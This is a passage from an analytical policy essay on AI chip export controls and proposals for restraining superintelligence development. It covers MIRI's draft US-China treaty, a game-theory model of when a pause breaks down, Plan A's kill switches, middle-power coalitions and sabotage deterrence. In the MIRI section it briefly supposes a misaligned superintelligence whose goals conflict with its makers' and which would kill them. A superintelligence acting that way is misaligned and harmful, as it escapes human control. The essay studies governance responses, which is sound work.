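| October 2023 | Stricter performance limits; licences for Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most countries | Tighter, but never enforced |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall below the limits | Tighter |
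| May–July 2025 | Licences for chip design software, withdrawn after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets | Tighter, then looser |
| August 2025 | H20 sales approved, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government | Looser |
| September–November 2025 | Controls on companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, then suspended for a year | Tighter, then looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for some stronger chips | Looser |
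| November 2026 | Licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

Under the January 2026 rule, Nvidia's shipments of a licensed chip to China can be no more than half of its shipments to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). The latest change closes a gap in earlier rules, under which a Chinese company could rent time on chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to import.

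Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the new rule, in force since 19 November. Exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between buildings.

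Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for many American-owned buyers. Morrison Foerster calls the government's claims about the legality of earlier data centre arrangements contestable. If operators followed the rules in force at the time, they may now be penalised, which makes compliance look less safe.

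Congress may go further. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the annual defence bill released on 8 December 2026 contains three chip measures. The House could vote on the bill within days. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips, and the MATCH Act would push allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. SIPRI cites American observers who think the MATCH Act would probably fail unless Washington resumed negotiations with its allies. In July, China denounced the plans as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

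### Slower, but by how much?

Smugglers have supplied China with some of the AI chips that export controls forbid, though outsiders can estimate the number only roughly. The Center for a New American Security put the number smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. American prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, helped divert chips to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

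China's own production is growing from a low base. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026. Huawei had earlier obtained some of its chips from TSMC. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC chip in a Huawei processor, and TSMC stopped supplying another Chinese company that had ordered matching parts.

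The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best Chinese models since 2023 have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. The controls do not explain the whole gap, since American companies also started earlier and spent more. The small size of the gap does not prove that the controls failed, because Chinese developers had stockpiled chips, rented others abroad and bought weaker versions legally. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He had an interest in saying so, since DeepSeek would gain if the controls were lifted, but the scale of the smuggling also suggests that computing power is scarce in China.

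### China's turn to withhold

China dominates the processing of rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. It began restricting exports of critical materials in 2023, at first in response to American technology controls. It has since used the restrictions to retaliate against tariffs, and against Japan after the Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan. SIPRI points out that the restrictions have also given China a much more detailed picture of which foreign companies depend on its products.

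China has won more concessions with its export controls than the United States has with its own. In July 2025 Washington dropped its licence requirements for chip design software when China agreed to resume licensing magnet exports. That October China announced much broader restrictions, then suspended them after President Trump met President Xi in South Korea. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) describes the American side of the truce, in which Washington suspended its rule on companies half owned by blacklisted firms. In both cases China wanted a specific measure withdrawn and offered specific relief, and Washington could meet the demand quickly. The United States has mostly tried to keep China behind in AI, and China could meet that demand only by agreeing not to catch up.

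Counter-controls also reduce what members of any coalition gain from punishing. In the example of the nine punishers, each loses 0.3 by taking part, and a pivotal member would save 2 a year. If the target can cut off materials worth another 2 a year to each of them, even a member that is sure it is pivotal would lose more by punishing than it would save.

### Slowing a rival or changing its conduct

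Denying a state strategic goods can slow it down even if its intentions stay the same, but it gives the state a reason to change course only if doing so would get the goods released. In the deterrence formula, (q − r)F ≥ s(T − C), withholding chips regardless of conduct lowers s, the chance of success, but also makes r equal to q, so losing the chips does not deter defection.

Suppose a state would gain 2 from a forbidden AI project, and access to foreign chips is worth 4 to it. If a coalition withholds the chips whatever the state does, the project's chance of success falls to one in two. The state still expects to gain 1, so it goes ahead. Now suppose the coalition sells the chips and stops if it discovers the project, but always discovers it too late to prevent its success. If the chance of discovery is 60 percent, the state expects to lose 2.4 from the cutoff, which is more than it would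 gain from the project, so it refrains. If the chance is 40 percent, it expects to lose only 1.6, so it goes ahead with the coalition's chips and is certain to succeed.

Conditional supply is therefore a gamble, and in the example the coalition should sell only if it thinks the state is more likely than not to be deterred. Supporters of unconditional denial doubt, with good reason, that deterrence will work. Outsiders may not be able to tell what a data centre is training, the seller can't take back chips it has already delivered, and there is no agreed limit on AI that China could be rewarded for observing.

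Defenders of chip controls can also point to CoCom. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that NATO chose in the early 1950s to offset the Soviet bloc's larger forces with better technology, and had to control exports to keep that lead. The aim was to preserve an advantage in any future war, which did not require the Soviet Union to change its behaviour. If chip controls have the same purpose, it is unfair to judge them by whether China changes its policy. An unconditional ban is also simpler to run, because suppliers do not have to agree each year on whether the buyer has behaved.

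The advantage may not last, because denial gives the target a reason to build its own industry. If domestic chips replace a tenth of the original loss each year, the value of foreign access in the example drops from 4 to 2.8 after three years. With a 60 percent chance of discovery, the expected loss is then about 1.7, too little to deter. China had wanted its own chip industry since long before 2022, but the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who could no longer buy better products abroad. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying even the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed, which gave China less to lose if a coalition withheld them.

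Nvidia argues that selling to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That would preserve the threat of cutting off chips later, but only if Washington reserved the threat for a defined violation. So far, Washington has traded access to chips for rare earths and a share of the revenue, neither of which is related to restraint in AI. China could accept limits on AI and still lose access to chips in a dispute over tariffs.

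SIPRI distinguishes export controls, which traditionally apply to all buyers and rest on shared rules about dangerous goods, from sanctions, which single out one state and try to change its behaviour. It argues that when governments use export controls to win trade concessions or hold back a rival, other states have less reason to trust the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the two similar groups that cover missiles and chemical and biological materials. The United States has also neglected these groups, and in March 2025 it reportedly restricted its officials' travel to Wassenaar meetings.

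Russia's obstruction at Wassenaar had already done some of the damage, because it left governments that wanted controls on new technologies little choice but to act outside the arrangement. Bromley and Maletta suggest reviewing China's stalled applications to join three of the four groups. Membership might draw China back towards common rules, but because the groups decide by consensus, it would also give China a veto over adding any new kind of chip to the Wassenaar list.

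## A proposed US-China agreement to halt superintelligence

The United States and China have never agreed on what restraint in AI would mean. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, offered a definition in a draft treaty. Its researchers think that building superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China first agree to stop the work, possibly for decades, and then bring in the rest of the world. They admit that neither government is ready to sign such an agreement.

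### What the draft would limit

Training an AI model takes a huge number of arithmetic operations, and the draft caps that number. Members could not train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. To use between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need permission and would have to let inspectors watch. They could keep running older models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations. The cap is low by recent standards. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

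Members could evade the caps by training in secret, so the draft also controls chips. Within 120 days, each member would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to a declared site, where inspectors could check how the chips were being used. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so the owner of a small private cluster could not easily break the ban. Members would also give up research into better training methods, because such research has cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year.

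In a post on cheating by members, MIRI guesses that chips equivalent to 10,000 to 500,000 H100s would escape the inspectors. At the speed the draft assumes, 10,000 H100s could reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day, and 10²⁶ operations in four months. Scher and colleagues set the cap below the level at which they expected models built with 2025 methods to be dangerous, so a state that crossed it would not yet have superintelligence.

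That safety margin depends on the research ban, which is the hardest part to police. MIRI has not settled on a definition of the forbidden research, though it hopes inspectors could focus on a few hundred key people. AI systems now do a growing share of this research. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could do this research, a treaty would have to control how members run existing models as well as how they train new ones.

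### A council of two

An Executive Council would govern the treaty. Its members would initially, and perhaps permanently, be the United States and China, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026. The council could act only if both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff. The effect of a refusal would depend on what the council was deciding.

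| Decision | Who must agree | If the United States or China refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Inspectors from both countries | No training |
| Sell chip-making equipment to a member | Both | No sale |
| Inspect a suspected site | Both | No inspection |
| Find a member guilty and penalise it | Both | No penalty |
| Sabotage, seize or bomb a project | Nobody else | The action can go ahead |

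Each government would have a veto over training and exports, like the one CoCom's members had, and a refusal would stop the dangerous activity. But each could also veto inspections and penalties, as Russia did to protect Syria.

Article X lets any member request a challenge inspection if it has credible information about a violation. Scher and colleagues modelled this on the chemical weapons treaty but reversed its most important rule. A chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council votes to stop it, while an AI inspection needs the consent of both council members. If both consent, the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and foreign officials can search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. The host must also have approved the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

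Under Article XI, a member that suspects another of cheating notifies that member and the council. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. The draft does not bar an accused council member from voting on its own case.

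This arrangement could work well against countries other than the United States and China. If a smaller member hid a data centre, both superpowers would have reason to act, and they could cut it off from chips and much of its trade. Non-members would face similar pressure, because members could not normally sell them AI chips, and MIRI suggests banning imports of their AI services too. Countries that joined could use the coalition's monitored chips. But the United States and China lead the world in AI, so they are the most likely to be accused of a dangerous violation, and they are also the only members that can block a ruling.

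The veto would let a government hide less than one might expect, because Article X obliges the technical staff to pass everything they learn to both governments, which would also keep using their own spies and satellites. Refusing an inspection would itself be some evidence of cheating. Cordell Hull reasoned this way in 1938, when Japan would not say what battleships it was building. But an innocent government might refuse to protect military secrets. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China is cheating, and expects China to refuse an inspection every time if it is cheating and a quarter of the time if it is not. A refusal would then raise Washington's estimate to 50 percent. That would justify more spying and perhaps sanctions, but hardly an attack on a nuclear power.

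Excluding the accused state from the vote would prevent it from blocking a decision against itself, but in a council of two, the accuser would be the only judge. A state that complied could not count on being left alone. Adding neutral members would help, and the draft allows the council to grow, but the two founders would have to agree to give up some of their power.

### Force without a vote

Article XII allows any member with credible evidence that a state is building ASI, or is about to, to take "Protective Actions" without asking the council, so a veto cannot block them. Except in an emergency, the member should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy them by military force.

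Scher and colleagues specify the assurances that must accompany such a threat. The attacker must publicly state which activities it is targeting and what would make it stop. It must end the attack once the coalition certifies that the work has ceased, or once the target has verifiably given up its chips. It may not use the attack to annex territory or change a regime. Saddam Hussein's government had no such assurance after 1997, when Washington said sanctions should stay even if Iraq disarmed.

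A clause in Article II weakens the assurance by treating any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A company that ran one forbidden training job without its government's knowledge could therefore give other members grounds to use force, although they would still have to respond proportionately.

The other members promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. This promise would be most useful when the target was in a third country. If the United States destroyed a data centre there, China would already have agreed not to retaliate, so a limited strike would be less likely to grow into a war between the two. If the data centre were in China, the promise would depend on a government that the United States had already accused of breaking the treaty. Even a small chance of an American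 strike might deter China because so much would be at stake, but the United States would be risking nuclear war too. The council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise an unjustified one, unless the attacker is a council member and blocks the ruling.

Article XV requires a state that wants to leave to give twelve months' notice, compared with three under the NPT. During that year the state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it remains open to attack afterwards if it works on ASI. These terms close the loophole that let North Korea leave the NPT with its reactor intact. But they also give a government that has decided to build ASI little reason to announce its departure, or to cooperate after announcing it.

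### Would a strike be lawful?

Article XII invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, on the grounds that superintelligence could arrive so fast and do so much harm that states may have to act before anyone has built it. The Charter forbids states to use force against each other, except in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" or when the Security Council authorises it.

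Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. They often cite a test from the *Caroline* incident of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American ship that was supplying Canadian rebels. Under that test, the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Far fewer lawyers accept preventive force against a danger that may arise later. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

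Training a model in a data centre is not an armed attack, and the data centre's owners may not intend any harm. MIRI's best reply is that it will be too late to respond once a superintelligence exists, so the last chance to stop it comes before anything that looks like an attack. The same argument would apply to many weapons programmes, so most governments have rejected it.

The draft's precedents do not settle the matter either. MIRI cites Chapter VII of the Charter, but that chapter lets the Security Council, not individual states, authorise force. The strikes on Iran show that governments sometimes attack to prevent a future danger, not that such attacks are legal. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that its writers are "not well-versed in international law".

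Treaty members would have weaker legal grounds than outsiders to object to an attack, because a state may consent to the use of force on its own territory. But a member could withdraw its consent as soon as an attack looked likely, and lawyers disagree about whether consent given years earlier would still count. Article 103 of the UN Charter also gives states' duties under the Charter priority over their duties under other treaties. Outsiders would not have consented, so a lawful attack on them would normally need the Security Council's approval. Even if the United States and China both voted for it, Britain, France or Russia could veto it.

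### Why cooperation ends at month 18.9

If neither superpower can safely bomb the other, and each can veto penalties against itself, the remaining threat is to start racing again. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tests whether that threat is enough to deter cheating. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it have both paused. Either can secretly resume, and the other restarts too if it finds out in time.

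Gan values survival at 1 for each country and sole control of advanced AI at a further 4. The two countries split the 4 equally unless one breaks out and the other does not respond. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
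| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 20% | 0.6 |

A successful breakout, for example, yields 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. The payoffs make this a prisoner's dilemma. Let q be the probability that the rival discovers a breakout in time. The violator then gets 1.0 with probability q and 3.2 otherwise, for an average of 3.2 − 2.2q. If q is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent, this average is no more than the 2.5 the violator would get from cooperating.

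A 32 percent chance of detection deters because a violator that gets caught loses so much. But a government that broke the agreement anyway would have a 68 percent chance of succeeding. A leader who valued control a little more than Gan assumes, or who liked to gamble, might accept those odds. Better monitoring would lower them, but in Gan's example, the most monitoring that either country would pay for raises the chance of detection only to about 49 percent at the start of the pause.

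The reason is that monitoring must not lower a country's payoff by more than cooperation raises it. Inspectors catch violators at random times, on average m times a month, so the chance of at least one finding in a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). This chance reaches the 32 percent needed for deterrence when mw is 0.383. With a 12-month window, m has to be 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. In Gan's model, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, the window must be at least 6.9 months for deterrence to work.

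At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped advancing. This is longer than the original six-month gap because the follower makes about four-fifths of its progress by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as it gets closer. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster.

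| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would cost so much that both countries would rather race and receive a payoff of 1.0.

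Nearly every number behind that date is an assumption. Gan chose the catastrophe risks, the monitoring cost, the growth of computing power and a fixed 12-month window for detecting a breakout by the leader. Gan also chose the values of survival and control, and says that no evidence guides them. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, an American research group. The example also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that a country can restart instantly.

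How long cooperation lasts depends heavily on the assumptions. If restarting takes one month, cooperation lasts only until month 14.8. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and at Gan's monitoring cost the pause could never begin.

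The game also assumes that even a temporary lead is worth having. In Gan's simulation, if a follower overtook a paused leader, the leader would restart and still reach the most advanced AI first. The model's finding that a breakout gets quicker as long as computing power grows during a pause is more reliable than the date it predicts.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argued in 2025 that verification-based agreements give a defector a smaller head start. Gan's model suggests that a short head start becomes more dangerous as a pause goes on. A follower that stayed hidden for seven months would still be well short of the leader's position if it began defecting on the first day of the pause, but would have passed the leader if it began after two years.

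Article VI of MIRI's draft lets the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. If total computing power stopped growing, catch-up time would stop shrinking. But both governments would have to agree on the limit, and whichever expected to gain more from new chips could refuse.

Harsher penalties would also help. If a caught violator faced sanctions as well as a renewed race, and the sanctions lowered its payoff by another 1, to 0, the chance of detection needed to deter it would fall to 22 percent and the shortest workable window to 4.4 months. On Gan's figures, cooperation would then last until about month 30. But if those sanctions depended on Article XI, the violator could veto them.

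### Plan A and its kill switches

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, sets out a different deal between the United States and China. The group, headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan, the two governments reach a deal in 2029 and slow AI progress. They pause in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and go on to superintelligence in 2040. Both keep building data centres throughout, and they publish their frontier research.

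Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the deal has to be "trustless", meaning that each side would benefit even if it expected the other to cheat as hard as it could. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and put all chips, old and new, in data centres that both could audit.

If the deal broke down, the US and China would destroy the computing power they had added since it began, an arrangement the plan calls mutually assured compute destruction (MACD). One method, mentioned in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, is kill switches that each country would hold over the other's chips. Another is to put data centres where the rival could easily attack them. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a critic who cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres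 on the grounds that Canada is "a soft target for the US". Scher and colleagues considered both kill switches and sites in third countries, but left them out of MIRI's draft to keep its deterrents to a minimum.

MACD would avoid several of the draft's weaknesses. A government with a kill switch could act within minutes, without a vote or bombers. Removing the new chips would also undo the growth that shortens Gan's window. But according to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a country can destroy its rival's computing power only if it is willing to lose its own. Suppose the new data centres are worth 3 units to each country. Neither would sacrifice them over a violation that did it 2 units of harm, so a patient violator could cheat in steps of that size. The same essay criticizes the plan for covering monitoring and destruction at length but including almost nothing about how the two governments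 would make decisions. Without a procedure for judging violations, each government would have to decide alone whether a suspicious reading justified destroying both countries' data centres.

Destroying chips would also make hidden ones more important. If computing power had grown a hundredfold and both sides then destroyed their new chips, a secret stock equal to 0.1 percent of the total before the destruction would equal about 10 percent of what was left.

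Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticizes the decision to keep building. It reports that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040 while the deal held software back. The first increase is slightly faster than the growth in Gan's model. AI could then improve itself 25 times as fast as if there had never been a deal if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that some research steps take a fixed amount of time however many chips are available. That is a good reason to doubt the factor of 600, but the danger would still grow with the number of chips. According to Mowshowitz, MACD is part of the plan's answer to Forethought's objection, so the plan's safety depends heavily on switches that neither side could secretly disable.

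In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that the two governments could run such a system. He argues that the plan gives the United States Chinese-style command over industry, gives China American-style openness to audits, and leaves the commitment problem unsolved.

Plan A rejects a complete shutdown like MIRI's, arguing that such an agreement would become unstable unless countries kept getting some of the benefits of progress. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, but he thinks that trying it might produce evidence that would persuade world leaders to shut the work down.

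### Does either side want to cheat?

The discussion so far assumes that each government would want to break out of the agreement if it could get away with it. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman dispute this in *The Manhattan Trap*. They regard the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, because the winner could lose control of what it built, and the race itself could start a war. If both governments understood this, an agreement would need good evidence of compliance but little enforcement.

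MIRI's researchers largely share this view of the dangers. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the draft, one of them says that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over its enemies, but a misaligned ASI, one whose goals conflict with its makers' goals, would kill its makers too.

A moderate change in one assumption would turn the prisoner's dilemma in Gan's game into a trust dilemma. An unanswered breakout is worth 5(1 − p) − 0.8, where p is the chance that it ends in catastrophe. Gan sets p at 20 percent. If p were above 34 percent, an unanswered breakout would be worth less than the 2.5 from cooperating, and a government that trusted its rival would have no reason to cheat.

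Either government could still start a race out of fear that the other won't pause. If p is 40 percent, a breakout has a payoff of 2.2 and waiting while the rival advances has a payoff of 0.4, so a government should pause only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will too.

Katzke and Futerman's argument also depends on what governments believe. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent. This estimate is not quite the same as p, but a leader who used it as p in the formula would want to break out. A single such government would bring back the prisoner's dilemma for its rival, which would have to deter it. Scher and colleagues wrote Article XII partly for leaders who wrongly think that a recklessly built ASI would benefit them.

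The more a government fears superintelligence, the less believable its threat to resume racing becomes. In Gan's game, a country that discovers a breakout gets a payoff of 0.6 by waiting, and does better by racing only if the chance of catastrophe in a race is below about 53 percent. The AI Futures Project's scenario implies an 80 percent chance, so the leader would rather let its rival win. After 6.1 months of safety research during the pause, a race would be safe enough to make the threat credible, but at Gan's monitoring cost the agreement would then last only until month 10.4. A government that agreed with MIRI would need a threat it would be willing to carry out, such as disabling the violator's chips.

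## Middle-power coalitions and threats of sabotage against AI projects

MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A both depend on a deal between the United States and China. A group of researchers has drafted an agreement that could start without either country. It is meant for middle powers such as Germany, Japan, Canada and India, which have large economies but little chance of winning a race to superintelligence. They would try to stop both superpowers from building it, first with sanctions, then with force if sanctions failed. Other strategists expect rivals to restrain each other without a treaty, by threatening sabotage.

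### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

The drafters think most middle powers are heading for what they call the Vassal's Wager. A government that can neither win the AI race nor stop it allies itself with a superpower and hopes the winner will respect its sovereignty. The bet succeeds only if the superpower keeps control of its AI and also keeps its word, and the middle power has little influence over either.

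The alternative agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. As under the Montreal Protocol, this threshold would keep the first countries to sign from bearing the costs alone. Members would then stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. A non-member could end the restrictions on it by accepting limits and inspections like those in MIRI's draft.

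The coalition would publish red lines for increasingly dangerous kinds of AI research, each with its own penalty. The penalties would escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty together to spread the target's retaliation among them. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. This claim has the same legal weakness as Article XII of MIRI's draft, which Scher and colleagues restrict to narrow, targeted operations.

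The population threshold is the harder of the two to meet. The European Union and Japan together produce about a fifth of the world's output but have only about 7 percent of its people. The coalition would therefore need India or several other large developing countries, which may be reluctant to give up foreign AI services they can't yet replace.

### What the members could withhold

MIRI argues that a coalition can enforce a halt without worldwide membership if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Middle powers could control most of the factories if Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all joined. But the chip designers and the largest cloud services are mostly American, and the foreign factories depend on American tools, so the United States could respond to an embargo by shutting down much of the coalition's chip production.

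An embargo would not remove the chips a superpower already has. If its computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, starting the embargo a year late leaves it with four times as much computing power as starting on time. The coalition could also do less to China than to the United States, because China has already lost access to the best Dutch chipmaking machines and many of the best chips.

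Three of the four key suppliers rely on the United States for their defence against China or North Korea, and the fourth, the Netherlands, relies on it through NATO. Miller found that this kind of dependence helped the United States keep friendly states from building nuclear weapons. It could also keep the four suppliers from joining an embargo against the United States.

### Sanctions against a government that expects to win

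Trade sanctions would usually hurt a coalition member more than the superpower. In 2024 Canada sent about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, and these were worth about 18 percent of Canadian GDP. American exports to Canada were worth little more than 1 percent of American GDP. A coalition can seriously damage the superpower's economy by combining many such small losses, but each member would still bear a large loss of its own.

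The damage would also have to outweigh what the superpower hoped to win. Suppose isolation does it 4 units of damage a year and it values victory at 40. If it expects the race to last ten years, the total damage will equal the value of victory, and only a certainty of winning would justify going on. With five years left, a 50 percent chance of winning is enough, and with two years left, 20 percent is enough.

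The drafters concede that even complete isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach, and they write that members should therefore act early. In reply to a critic, one of them expected that the coalition would have to use at least some of its penalties. Sanctions might still slow the superpower's AI programme, which would give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent. But deterrence would then depend on force in the cases that matter most, and few middle powers could credibly threaten a nuclear-armed superpower.

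### One member at a time

A superpower can break up a coalition by retaliating against one member at a time. Suppose there are ten members, each values the agreement at 3 units, and the superpower can do 10 units of harm. If it spreads the harm evenly, each member loses 1 and all of them stay. If it concentrates the harm on one member, that member loses 10 and is better off leaving. The superpower can then do the same to the next member. When members act in unison, the superpower loses the excuse that one government started the quarrel, but it can still choose which of them to punish.

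American trade policy already works this way. Opinio Juris' *Unequal Treaties Revisited* (2026) describes separate agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia that spare their exports from American trade restrictions if they match American tariffs on Chinese goods. The weaker side takes on most of the obligations. But pressure can also drive partners away. China Focus' *The Alliance Tax* notes that Canada reached a preliminary trade deal with China in January 2026, a week before its prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum that middle powers could no longer count on alliances for their prosperity and security.

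The same drafter admitted that the first version of the agreement did not deal with this problem, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave. In the example, the penalty would have to be at least 7 to keep the targeted member in. The other nine would then be threatening an ally already under attack, and such a threat is hard to believe. If each of them instead paid the targeted member 1, it would lose only 1, like everyone else, and would stay. A compensation fund would therefore suit the coalition better than a threat, although the members would have to agree on it before the first attack.

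The drafter also replied that members must be deeply convinced of the danger. A government that expects superintelligence to end its country's independence, even in the best case, is hard to bribe if it thinks the coalition will collapse without it. But if it expects the other members to carry on, it can accept the superpower's offer and still hope they will stop the race.

The drafters expect that if the coalition grew large enough, the superpowers would stop racing and join, because each could isolate the other by signing first. The superpower that was behind would have the stronger motive, since it would give up a race it was losing and gain allies against the leader. But it would also have to admit inspectors and trust the coalition to punish the leader as promised.

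Other proposals would have middle powers gain influence by taking part in AI development. Forethought suggests that they help the United States beat China and use its need for their help as leverage. Uppsala University (2026) published a memo proposing that they pool their chips, energy, talent and data to build competitive models of their own. According to the memo, a country that relies on foreign AI can lose access to it, while one that avoids it may fall irreversibly behind. Both plans offer a government economic benefits sooner than a halt would, but the Uppsala plan would also add a competitor to the race.

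### Threatening to break the machine

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will restrain each other even without a treaty. They expect any state that bids for dominance through AI to face preventive sabotage by its rivals, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). To make it more stable, they recommend measures such as an agreed ladder of escalation and inspections of data centres.

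The name is a deliberate reference to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) acknowledge in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the two work differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes the response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to giving a rival dominance |
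| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the offender loses | Its cities | Its project |
| Does the victim need to know who did it? | Yes | No |
| What the defender must be able to do | Strike back after being hit | Reach the rival's data centres |

MAIM is therefore mainly a form of denial. A group of critics led by Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, objected that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Iklé made the same objection to restorative penalties. Suppose a state loses 0.5 by bidding for dominance, whether or not it succeeds, and gains 2.5 if it does. It will try unless it expects sabotage to have at least an 80 percent chance of stopping it.

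Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would also have to pay to protect its project, which would leave less for research. If protection raised the total cost to 1.25, a 50 percent chance of sabotage would be enough to deter the state. But protection would also lower the chance of sabotage. They add that MAIM would still be useful even if it only pushed a determined rival towards less dangerous methods.

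MAIM needs no treaty or vote, so even a state with no hope of winning the AI race could use it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because China can still compete. But there is again a free-rider problem, because sabotage by one country would protect all the leader's other rivals. China might prefer to let Russia take the risk.

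### Where is the line?

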